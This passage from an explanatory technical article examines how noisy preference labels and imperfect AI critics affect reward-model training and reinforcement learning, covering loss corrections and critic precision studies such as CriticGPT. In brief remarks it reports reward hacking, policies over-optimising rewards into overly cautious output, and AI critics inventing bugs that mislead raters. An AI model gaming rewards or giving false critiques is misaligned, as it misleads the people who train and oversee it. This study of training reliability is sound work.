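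Wu also tested how well the reward models select answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked its highest-scoring answer from samples of up to 64. Wu then scored the selected answers with the reward model trained on the original labels. The gain from selection shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and at 50% the selected answers were no better than random ones. But the noisy reward models' own scores kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer watching those scores would have seen apparent progress. The test measures agreement with the original reward model, whose scores may differ from what people prefer.

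Random errors also bias the reward model, since its reliance on length grew as the labels got worse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes flawed reward models to noisy annotations combined with neural networks' tendency to learn shortcuts such as length. Averaging removes the random part of the errors, but with a fixed amount of data, a weaker signal makes the model more likely to learn shortcuts.

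*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward model that learns from graded preferences. The researchers used HelpSteer2, in which annotators rate on a seven-level scale how much better or worse one answer is than another. They replaced some ratings with random ones, retrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured its accuracy on RewardBench.

| Share of ratings replaced at random | RewardBench accuracy |
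|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.532 |

Replacing half of the ratings with random ones halves the signal, as reversing 25% of ordinary preference labels would, because a random rating often points the right way by chance. The weaker critics in Elasky and colleagues' study, with J between 0.42 and 0.46, would leave a similar amount of signal under the simple rater model. With half of the ratings replaced, accuracy fell much more on reasoning questions (from 0.804 to 0.619) than on safety questions (from 0.897 to 0.878). The reasoning scores did not fall steadily as noise increased, so their exact values mean little.

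Errors in the strength of a preference were almost harmless. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every rating one level up or down at random, accuracy was 0.846, about the same as with the original ratings. Such a shift can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it never reverses a preference.

Both experiments kept the dataset size fixed. The bounds predict some loss of accuracy at a fixed size, because halving the signal has roughly the same effect as discarding three quarters of the labels. The lower scores are thus compatible with the claim that errors average out, but they don't test its central prediction that adding noisy labels would restore the lost accuracy.

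### Random errors in reinforcement learning

When a verdict is itself the reward, averaging takes place over training steps instead of labels. *Rate or Fate?* analyses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In this method the policy writes several answers to a question, a verifier scores each one 0 or 1, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. GRPO also divides each score's distance from the average by σ, the standard deviation of the scores. If w is the share of wrong answers, the analysis gives

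dw/dt = −c · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²,

where c is the learning rate. For any positive J, w keeps falling towards zero, so noise changes the speed of learning but not its destination. The paper estimates that J = 0.5 requires about twice as many steps as a perfect verifier.

Gupta and Joshi trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial verifier errors. At J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were misses, compared with 20.8 for a clean reward. The noisy runs improved but did not match the clean run in the same amount of training.

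The factor σ may explain why false alarms did less damage than misses. If 80% of the policy's answers are wrong, a verifier with a false-alarm rate of 60% and a miss rate of 10% has J = 0.3 and J/σ = 0.82. Exchanging the two rates leaves J unchanged but lowers J/σ to 0.63, so learning is slower. The order reverses when 80% of the answers are right. By this formula, false alarms slow learning less than misses do when the policy is weak, and more when it is strong.

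The prediction that noise affects only speed also assumes training without a KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi point out that with a penalty, the final policy depends on J. Errors that depend only on correctness reduce the expected reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to J, so by the closed form from the first section, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(J/β). With β = 0.1, a policy that starts at 20% accuracy ends above 99.9% with a clean reward, but at about 83% with J = 0.3. More training at the same β would not close this accuracy gap.

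Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, report high tolerance to incorrect rewards. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for all answers to a randomly chosen share of the questions. With 40% of the questions affected, accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for correct rewards. At 50%, where the reward carries no information, training collapsed.

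Another of their experiments makes this result less impressive. When they rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" without checking any answers, the same model peaked at 70.21%. Correct rewards raised the peak only about 5.6 points above that, and the 40% flips removed 3.8 of those points. Most of the rise from 5% seems to come from abilities the model already had.

Weaker models tolerate less noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same setup with 30% of the questions flipped, although J was still 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also finds that tolerance of noisy rewards depends on how well the model's existing abilities match the task.

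Lv and colleagues also trained policies with actual reward models on open-ended questions. In a comparison on 200 questions, the policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model had only a 4% net advantage in wins over the one trained with a 75% accurate model, but the policy trained with a 65% accurate model was clearly worse. The less accurate reward models had received less training, so their errors were probably not random.

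Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, repeated the main training runs several times, which gives a better idea of the uncertainty. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and reversed all test results for a random share of the question groups. The average score late in training was within 1 percentage point of the noise-free score of 0.890 at the tested noise rates up to 20%, and 2 points below it at 30%. At 20%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance dropped substantially at 40%.

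They explain this tolerance with a short derivation. Reversing every reward in a group changes the sign of each answer's advantage, which is the normalised distance of its reward from the group average. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, the same factor as for uniform label noise. The training signal therefore points in the right direction on average when p is below one half. This relationship is only approximate because GRPO uses clipping to limit large updates.

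The argument does not apply directly to errors that affect single answers, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group. Plesner and colleagues compared four kinds of error at the same 10% rate. The table gives the best validation score for two models.

| What each error reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All test results for all answers in a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
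| One test's results for all answers in a group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All test results for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test result for one answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors on single answers lower performance by 3 to 5 points, several times the loss from reversing whole groups. Several of these figures come from only one or two runs, but both models show the same pattern. Lv and colleagues reversed whole questions because they expected errors on single answers to have little effect on final performance. These results suggest otherwise, which matters for critics because a false alarm usually affects one answer, not the whole group.

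Errors that repeat on the same question are harder to average out. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports losses of up to 11.4% that grow with the share of wrong reference answers. Gupta and Joshi note that these answers came from the model's own mistakes. A model trained with only wrong references did worse than one rewarded only for using the right format. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used similar errors, replacing correct references with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the references replaced, most test results stayed close to those from clean data. But a Llama model learned the wrong answers to mathematics problems almost as fast as the right ones, which suggests memorisation.

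Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. These verifiers resemble a critic more closely than the random errors do. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for real tests. Each result comes from a single run. The two verifiers also differed in both how often and where they erred, so the experiment does not show which difference caused the larger drop in score with the smaller verifier.

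## The view that a corrected loss removes the errors

On this view, developers who know how often the labels are wrong can change the training loss so that the errors cancel on average, rather than relying on correct labels to outweigh wrong ones. They do not need to find out which labels are wrong. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) proved that a classifier trained to minimise the changed loss on enough noisy labels comes close to the lowest loss it could reach on clean ones, whatever the distribution of the clean data.

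Training on unchanged labels keeps most pairs in the right order, but it shrinks the score gaps. Keeping the order also depends on having a flexible model. Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that for some datasets a linear scoring rule can separate the clean data perfectly, yet training with the logistic loss under uniform noise produces a rule no better than guessing, as van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) recount in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*. Large neural networks do not have this limitation. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) grant that such networks should not need a correction in principle, but expect one to help when data are limited.

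### Two equations for two error rates

Suppose a critic labels single answers as sound or flawed, and a reward model learns from these labels. As before, the critic flags a sound answer with probability a and a flawed one with probability s. For a given score, let L_S be the loss if the label is "sound" and L_F the loss if it is "flawed". The developer needs two corrected losses, C_S for answers recorded as sound and C_F for answers recorded as flawed. Averaged over the critic's errors, they must equal the loss on the correct label:

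- for a sound answer, (1 − a)·C_S + a·C_F = L_S
- for a flawed answer, (1 − s)·C_S + s·C_F = L_F

Multiplying the first equation by s and the second by a, then subtracting, eliminates C_F. A similar step eliminates C_S. The solution is

C_S = (s·L_S − a·L_F) / (s − a)

C_F = ((1 − a)·L_F − (1 − s)·L_S) / (s − a).

Both denominators are J. For the critic with s = 0.7 and a = 0.1, C_S is 1.17·L_S − 0.17·L_F, and C_F is 1.5·L_F − 0.5·L_S. A sound answer gets C_S 90% of the time and C_F 10% of the time, so the L_F terms cancel on average and its expected loss is exactly L_S.

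The equations hold at every score, so Natarajan and colleagues call the corrected loss unbiased. With enough noisy labels, the reward model that minimises this loss also minimises the ordinary loss on clean labels.

They also give a simpler method for cases that need only a yes-or-no verdict, which is to weight the two labels differently in the loss. This critic passes 90% of sound answers and 30% of flawed ones, so an answer with an even chance of being sound passes 60% of the time. A learner should therefore call an answer sound only if its chance of passing is above 60%, not 50%. The weights move the threshold from 50% to 60%.

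### The corrected loss for preference pairs

A preference label needs only one error rate e, because swapping the answers at random makes position errors uniform. The two equations then have the same form, and the corrected loss for a pair is

C = [(1 − e)·L(recorded label) − e·L(reversed label)] / (1 − 2e).

At a flip rate of 20%, the weights are 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 on the recorded label and −0.2/0.6 = −0.33 on the reversed one. Take the earlier pair with a gap of 2, where the logistic loss is 0.13 for a correct label and 2.13 for a reversed one. The corrected loss is

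- 1.33 × 0.13 − 0.33 × 2.13 = −0.54 if the recorded label is correct
- 1.33 × 2.13 − 0.33 × 0.13 = 2.79 if it is wrong.

Labels are correct 80% of the time and wrong 20%, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, which equals the loss on the clean label.

The logistic loss also allows a shorter form. Let z be the recorded winner's score minus the recorded loser's. Reversing the label adds exactly z to the loss (here 0.13 becomes 2.13), so

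C(z) = L(z) − z · e/(1 − 2e).

The correction therefore adds a constant push towards the recorded winner, with strength 0.33 when e is 0.2. Subtracting a straight line leaves the curvature of the loss unchanged, so the corrected loss stays convex and is no harder to minimise for a linear model. But because the push does not fade as the gap grows, a reward model large enough to memorise its labels could lower the corrected loss without limit by widening every gap in favour of the recorded winner. Developers have to prevent this, for example by bounding the scores or stopping training early.

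In the simple critic model, the flip rate e is (1 − J)/2, so 1 − 2e equals J. The correction for pairs therefore divides by the same number as the correction for single verdicts. A critic with J near zero gives the method very little information.

### How the variance grows

The corrected loss has the right average, but individual values can be far from it. At a gap of z, the values for a correct and a reversed label differ by z/(1 − 2e), which gives a variance of

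e(1 − e)z² / (1 − 2e)².

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive the same expression except for the constant factor in the denominator. They also estimate that training with the corrected loss takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as training on clean data. The table uses both formulas.

| Flip rate e | J | Weight on the recorded label | Weight on the reversed label | Standard deviation at a gap of 2 | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
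|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.75 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 2.29 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 4.90 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 5.50 | −4.50 | 9.95 | 100 |

The last column matches the factor by which ignoring uniform noise increased the number of labels needed, which was 1/κ² with κ equal to J. The correction restores the size of the gaps but not the information lost to noise. For the weakest critic in Elasky and colleagues' study, with J = 0.42, a developer would need nearly six times as many labels as with clean data.

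Natarajan and colleagues' experiments show this effect on small datasets. On artificial data that a line could separate, the corrected logistic loss reached 98.5% accuracy with 40% of the labels reversed. On a heart disease dataset with 270 cases, accuracy fell from 83% with 20% of the labels reversed to 57% with 40% reversed. By the formula, 270 labels at a 40% flip rate are equivalent to about 11 clean ones.

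### Forward and backward correction

The unbiased loss works back from the recorded label to the loss on the correct one, so Patrini and colleagues call it backward correction. They compare it with forward correction, which applies the noise to the model's prediction instead. If the reward model gives the recorded winner a probability of σ(z) of being truly preferred, the predicted probability of the recorded label is

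(1 − e)·σ(z) + e·σ(−z).

The forward loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. With a gap of 2 and a flip rate of 20%, the reward model predicts that the better answer wins 88% of clean comparisons and 73% of recorded ones. If the better answer does win 73% of the recorded comparisons, the forward loss is lowest at a gap of 2, the correct value.

Patrini and colleagues prove that both corrected losses are minimized by the same model as the clean loss. Averaged over the label noise, the backward loss also equals the clean loss for every other model, but the forward loss may not.

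The two methods also respond differently to labels that contradict the reward model. When the model scores one answer 6 points above the other, a label for the lower-scored answer pulls the gap back with strength 1.33 under backward correction, but only 0.007 under forward correction, which treats such a label as almost certainly flipped. The weak pull limits the damage from isolated label errors, but makes it hard for training to correct a reward model that is confidently wrong.

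Forward correction usually did better than backward correction in Patrini and colleagues' experiments. In one, they trained a 32-layer network on images in ten classes, after changing 60% of the labels in five classes to that of a similar class. Accuracy was 54% without correction, 74% with backward correction and 88% with forward correction, compared with 90% when the network was trained on the original labels. Patrini and colleagues suspect that inverting the noise causes numerical problems or changes the loss so much that it becomes hard to optimise.

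A preference label has only two classes, and the difference between backward and forward correction was small in the researchers' two-class test. They reversed 40% of the labels for one sentiment in a set of film reviews and 5% for the other. Accuracy was 58% without correction, 82% with backward correction and 81% with forward correction, compared with 87% without added noise. The researchers supplied the true error rates in all these comparisons.

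### Why label smoothing stays biased

Label smoothing looks much like the unbiased loss but has the opposite effect on the gaps. It trains on

(1 − e)·L(recorded label) + e·L(reversed label).

Eric Mitchell proposed this loss for DPO in 2023 and called it conservative DPO. It has a plus sign where the unbiased loss has a minus sign, and the two are easy to confuse. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the formula with the plus sign but calls it robust DPO, which is Chowdhury and colleagues' name for the unbiased loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the unbiased loss, with the minus sign and the division by 1 − 2e, and suggests that flip rates between 5% and 20% cover most real annotation noise.

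Smoothing in effect adds the noise a second time. An answer that should win 88% of comparisons wins 73% after 20% of the labels have flipped. Smoothing with e = 0.2 then fits a probability of 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.2, or about 64%. The table compares the losses in this case, and its middle columns show how strongly one label moves a gap of 2.

| Loss | Label that agrees with the scores | Label that contradicts them | Gap after training (true gap 2) |
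|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic | Widens by 0.12 | Narrows by 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing | Narrows by 0.08 | Narrows by 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Backward correction | Widens by 0.45 | Narrows by 1.21 | 2.00 |
| Forward correction | Widens by 0.09 | Narrows by 0.23 | 2.00 |

When the true gap is 2 and 20% of the labels flip, there are 2.7 agreeing labels for every contradicting one. Both corrections make one contradicting label cancel that many agreeing labels, instead of about seven. Smoothing pulls every gap towards a maximum of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so even an agreeing label narrows a gap of 2. That limit can prevent overconfidence, which is one reason to use smoothing, but it does not undo the noise.

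Chowdhury and colleagues show that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the forward loss, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) makes the same point. Chowdhury and colleagues reject both losses as biased, because neither equals the clean loss on average. This objection is weaker for forward correction, because Patrini and colleagues' theorem implies that the forward loss still leads to the correct reward model when data are plentiful, while the smoothed loss leads to one with gaps that are too small.

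### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues apply the unbiased loss to DPO. They prove a bound on how far the trained policy's average reward falls short of the best policy's. Up to constants, the shortfall is at most

(1/(1 − 2e)) · √(d/n),

where d is the number of trained parameters and n the number of labels. The bound assumes that the flip rate is known and uniform, that training changes only the weights on fixed features of each answer, and that the reference policy's answers cover those features well. For a full neural network, their estimate of the error includes a term that does not vanish with more labels. The theorem therefore supports the method for a simplified policy more than for a language model that developers train throughout.

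The researchers tested the method on IMDb film reviews. GPT-2 Large completed the openings of reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was higher for more positive reviews. The researchers dropped pairs with nearly equal rewards, kept 10,000 of the rest for training and reversed 40% of the labels at random. They trained some policies with DPO and others with a separate reward model and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The table gives the mean reward of the resulting reviews.

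| Training loss | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, noisy labels | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Label smoothing, noisy labels | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Unbiased loss, noisy labels | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The unbiased loss did best on noisy labels in both columns. Smoothing made DPO worse but improved the result with a separate reward model, so theory about the final gaps does not fully predict how smoothing affects a short training run.

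Some of the gain may come from larger updates. When the gap is zero and the flip rate is 40%, the corrected loss is five times as steep as the ordinary loss. Chowdhury and colleagues observe that robust DPO reached high rewards faster than the alternatives. A run with the ordinary loss and a larger learning rate would help show how much of the advantage comes from the correction itself.

Their second test used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, with no added noise. They tried flip rates from 10% to 40% and chose 10%, which gave the best accuracy on held-out preferences. An AI judge then compared the policies' replies with the replies people preferred. For Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for smoothing. For GPT-2 Large, the improvements were 24%, 22% and 18%. This test is closer to ordinary use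 than the IMDb test, but the true flip rate is unknown and may not equal the rate that gave the best accuracy.

### Losses that need no error rate

Some losses cancel uniform noise without a known flip rate. Their loss on a label and their loss on its reversal always add up to the same constant K:

loss(z) + loss(−z) = K.

With a flip rate of e, the average loss on a recorded label is (1 − e)·loss(z) + e·loss(−z). Substituting K − loss(z) for loss(−z) gives

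(1 − 2e)·loss(z) + eK.

This is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Neither change affects which reward model minimizes the loss, so the same model is best with or without the noise for any e below one half. This argument does not require a flexible model, unlike the argument for ignoring noise.

*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) calls losses with this property symmetric and notes that other work uses the term differently. Natarajan and colleagues, for instance, use it for a condition on the curvature of a loss. The logistic loss meets their condition but not the constant-sum one. Its two values add up to 1.39 at a gap of 0, 2.25 at a gap of 2 and 6.00 at a gap of 6. Noise therefore adds a term to the logistic loss that grows with the gap, so the gaps shrink.

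The simplest symmetric loss is the unhinged loss, 1 − z. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that it is the only convex symmetric loss, apart from rescaled or shifted versions. The unhinged loss has no lower limit, so training must bound the scores. The sigmoid loss σ(−z) stays between 0 and 1 but is harder to optimise because it is not convex. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) offers a general method for making other losses symmetric.

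With this robustness, the size of a score gap no longer reflects how often an answer wins. If an answer wins a share p of comparisons, its average sigmoid loss is p + (1 − 2p)·σ(z), where z is the score gap. For any p above one half, this loss keeps falling as z grows, so training makes the gap as large as it can whether the answer wins 51% or 99% of the time. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove the same for the unhinged loss with bounded scores. The logistic loss instead gives a gap of 0.04 at 51% and 4.6 at 99%.

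Losing this information matters for false alarms. In the used-car example, training with the logistic loss gives the shorter of two correct answers a lead of 0.354, while training to the optimum of a symmetric loss would make that lead as large as possible. The effect would be smaller in practice because training stops early and a reward model must fit many pairs at once.

Peer loss, which Yang Liu and Hongyi Guo introduced in 2020, also does not require a known noise rate. It takes the loss on each example and subtracts the loss on a randomly chosen prediction paired with a separately drawn random label. A model gains nothing under this loss by merely reproducing the overall frequency of the labels. When pairs are in random order, the random label is equally likely to favour either answer, so the expected peer loss is half the difference between the loss on the recorded label and the loss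 on the reversed one. With the logistic loss this is −z/2, a version of the unhinged loss, so it has the same problem with gap sizes.

### What SymPO found

Nishimori and colleagues' Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO) replaces the logistic loss in DPO with a symmetric one. It relies on their proof that ranking responses correctly is enough to improve the policy, even if the gaps between their rewards are wrong.

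In the first experiment, reward models were trained on pairs of handwritten digits, where the higher digit has the higher reward. With 20% of the labels reversed, models trained with the ordinary logistic loss ordered 73.9% of test pairs correctly, compared with 85.6% for the sigmoid loss and 86.8% for the ramp loss, which is symmetric and piecewise linear. With 40% reversed, the figures were 58.3%, 68.8% and 70.8%. The unhinged loss, which is also symmetric, reached only 77.7% even without added noise, so symmetry alone does not ensure high accuracy.

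The models trained on the same 10,000 pairs a hundred times, so they could easily have memorised wrong labels. The symmetric losses may have helped mainly by limiting this memorisation.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.2 3B on 20,000 preferences from each of two datasets: Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and UltraFeedback, whose preferences GPT-4 generated. Each run made one pass over the data. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's answers with reference answers, and the table shows the percentage of comparisons that the policy won.

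| Loss | Helpful-harmless, no added noise | Helpful-harmless, 40% reversed | UltraFeedback, no added noise | UltraFeedback, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Robust DPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| SymPO, ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| SymPO, sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss beat DPO in every column. On UltraFeedback it led by 3.0 points with the original labels and by 5.2 with 40% reversed, so the added flips account for about 2 points of the larger lead. The original labels contain errors too, and the sigmoid loss may handle those better, or it may suit the task for unrelated reasons. The ramp loss's score fell as much as DPO's on the helpful-harmless data.

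Robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO here, although it was given the true flip rate. This seems to contradict Chowdhury and colleagues' results, but the comparison may not test their loss. In the appendix to the SymPO paper, the robust DPO formula has a plus sign in place of the minus sign, which makes it a rescaled form of label smoothing. The conservative DPO formula has its two weights swapped. Without added noise, that formula would train the policy to prefer the rejected answers, yet the reported win rate was 84.3%, so it is probably a misprint. The robust DPO formula may also be a misprint, but the win rates are not enough to tell.

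### What the corrections assume

Forward correction, the unbiased loss and label smoothing all need a value for the flip rate. Developers who do not know it can try several and keep the one that works best on held-out labels, as both Natarajan and colleagues and Chowdhury and colleagues did. When Natarajan and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong rates, accuracy usually changed little. For preference pairs, the algebra suggests why. If an answer wins a share p̃ of recorded comparisons and the developer assumes a flip rate of ê, the unbiased loss aims for a clean win probability of

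(p̃ − ê) / (1 − 2ê).

This is above one half exactly when p̃ is, for any ê below one half. A wrong estimate of the noise rate therefore changes the gaps but not the order, and accuracy measures only the order.

Assuming the wrong flip rate can badly distort the gaps between scores. Suppose an answer should win 95% of comparisons and the true flip rate is 10%, so that it wins 86% of the recorded ones. If a developer assumes a flip rate of 20%, the corrected win probability is 110%. No finite gap can give that probability, so the unbiased loss keeps pushing the scores apart. Forward correction would also widen the gap without limit, but its gradient would shrink as the gap grew. Tuning for accuracy alone could miss both problems.

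The corrections also use the same flip rate for every pair. Luo and colleagues object that a single rate can't be used to identify which comparisons are wrong, and Xu and colleagues instead let the rate vary with the pair. Symmetric losses can tolerate varying rates. If each pair's flip rate is equal in both directions and below one half, the noise only changes how much that pair counts in training.

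The guarantees for all these methods require that flips do not favour one kind of answer. In the earlier example of a critic biased against unfamiliar library code, some sound programs won only 42.5% of their comparisons with subtly flawed ones. Ordinary training would score such a program 0.30 below the flawed one. The unbiased loss, given the correct average flip rate of 20%, would score it 0.51 below, because the correction widens gaps in the wrong direction as well as the right one. A symmetric loss would also rank these pairs wrongly, and would push their scores as far apart as training allows.

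## The view that the critic must be made more precise

The third view is that developers should reduce the critic's false alarms before they reach a rater or become a reward. Collecting more labels and correcting the loss both leave the critic unchanged, and neither helps on pairs where the critic's errors make the worse answer win most of the time. A critic's precision is the share of its reported flaws that are real, and its recall is the share of real flaws that it reports.

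### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI's 2024 CriticGPT was an early critic trained for use in preference labeling. McAleese and colleagues measured both the real problems it caught and the problems it invented. To get answers with known flaws, they had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this requirement.

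The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description. The contractor used seven-point scales to rate each critique's overall quality and whether it identified the inserted bug, missed a severe problem, or contained a nitpick or an invented problem. A reward model learned to predict the overall rating, and CriticGPT was trained by reinforcement learning to score highly on that model.

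CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per answer. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. It also invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Other contractors edited critiques that CriticGPT had written, and they deleted comments more often than they added them. The edited critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, though still more than critiques by people working alone.

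Those contractors wrote critiques rather than choosing between answers, but another experiment came closer to preference labeling. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one correct and one faulty, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic failed because it could not find the bugs, a problem that fewer false alarms would not have solved.

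### Trading completeness against spurious claims

Critiques that make more claims find more real bugs and contain more invented ones. To control this trade-off, the researchers added a search procedure. It forces the critic to begin a comment by quoting part of the answer, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and repeats this for four rounds. From the 28 resulting critiques, it selects the one with the highest value of

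reward model score + m × number of quoted passages,

where the developer chooses m. Suppose the best critique with two comments scores 1.2 and the best with four scores 0.9. The two extra comments lower the score by 0.3, so the search selects the longer critique if m is above 0.15. Across the four settings that the researchers tried, CriticGPT's critiques had between two and five comments on average. Higher settings gave more complete critiques with more spurious claims. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques achieved a better combination than any setting of the search alone.

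McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training because they considered it too expensive to collect preference labels and train a separate policy at each one. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better labels and a better policy, but warned that critics could introduce consistent new biases that harm training. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the work, acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after seeing invented problems. It does not report how often this happens, although the company was already starting to use such critics in its labeling process.

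### Why 76% is not a false-alarm rate

When CriticGPT reported a problem in an answer that a first rater had called flawless, reviewers marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% on a second rating without critiques. The other 76% are not all false alarms. Some may be real problems too small to change the rating much, or serious problems that the reviewer did not recognise. Some of the 24% may also be false alarms that the reviewer believed.

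The 76% is also a share of flagged answers, while the false-alarm rate a is a share of sound answers. Suppose all of the 76% were false alarms and 6% of the "flawless" answers were really flawed. The critic's false-alarm rate would be about 16% if it detected 80% of those flawed answers, and about 8% if it detected 40%.

### A critic trained mostly on flawed answers

Most of CriticGPT's training answers contained an inserted bug, but many of the answers that raters compare are sound. If a share q of answers is flawed, the precision of a critic's flags is

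qs / [qs + (1 − q)a].

A critic with s = 0.8 and a = 0.2 has a precision of 97% when 90% of answers are flawed, but 31% when 10% are. The same critic can therefore look reliable on altered code but raise mostly false flags on ordinary answers.

Training on flawed answers could also make a critic overestimate how common flaws are. Suppose a critic has learned that 90% of answers are flawed, and flags any answer that is more likely flawed than sound. It will pass an answer only if the evidence favours soundness by more than nine to one. If only 10% of the answers it reviews are flawed, it should flag one only when the evidence favours a flaw by that same margin.

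It is unknown whether CriticGPT acquired this habit, because both of its main test sets consisted of code with a known bug. They measured how often it invented problems in faulty code, not how often it flagged sound code. Before the search was added, CriticGPT was more conservative than ChatGPT, and it left out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Critics trained only on unaltered answers performed much worse. The researchers suspect this was because contractors agreed less about critiques when there was no known bug to refer to.

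### Precision in deployed code reviewers

OpenAI later put more weight on precision. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer for the company's Codex coding system. They accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. If P is the probability that a finding is correct, they want findings that maximise

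P × C_saved − C_check − (1 − P) × C_false,

where the three costs are the harm avoided by fixing a real bug, the effort of checking the finding and the damage from a false alarm. A finding is therefore worth reporting when

P > (C_check + C_false) / (C_saved + C_false).

For example, suppose that checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A bug that would waste an hour is worth reporting if P is above 21%, but for a fault that would waste only 6 minutes, the threshold is 94%. The formula discourages nitpicks as well as false alarms.

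The reviewer found more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole codebase and could run code. At OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This figure only approximates precision, since an author can ignore a correct comment about a trivial fault or act on a mistaken one. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) similarly measures the share of another review bot's suggestions that developers incorporated. It defines recall as the bot's share of all incorporated suggestions, which leaves out bugs that nobody noticed. It also counts precision as perfect for a code change with no suggestions, which favours a bot that makes few suggestions.

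Trębacz and colleagues do not apply the same priority to training, where they accept over-sensitive automated checks as rewards for a code-writing model because the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible. However, they warn that a model that over-optimises for such a reward may produce overly cautious or stylised outputs. According to the analysis in *Rate or Fate?*, J is what matters for such rewards, so extra sensitivity helps only if it raises the detection rate by more than it raises the false-alarm rate.

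### How well raters filter out wrong advice

Critics would not need to be so precise if raters could recognise false alarms. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants who saw an AI's suggestions adopted them in 77% of cases when the AI was right and 61% when it was wrong. If raters accepted real and false flags at these rates, the share of correct labels for a critic with s = 0.8 and a = 0.2 would fall from 80% to about 75%, because raters would discard many real flags along with the false ones. The AI had low confidence on the items in this study, so raters may filter better on ordinary ones.

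*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared assisted and unassisted raters on 3,957 questions about topics such as factual accuracy, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. Some assisted raters saw up to three candidate answers, with reasons, from Anthropic's Sonnet model. Others worked through subtasks that Google's Gemini had partly filled in. The table gives the accuracy of the most common answer among three raters.

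| Questions | Unassisted | With Sonnet's candidates | Unassisted | With Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

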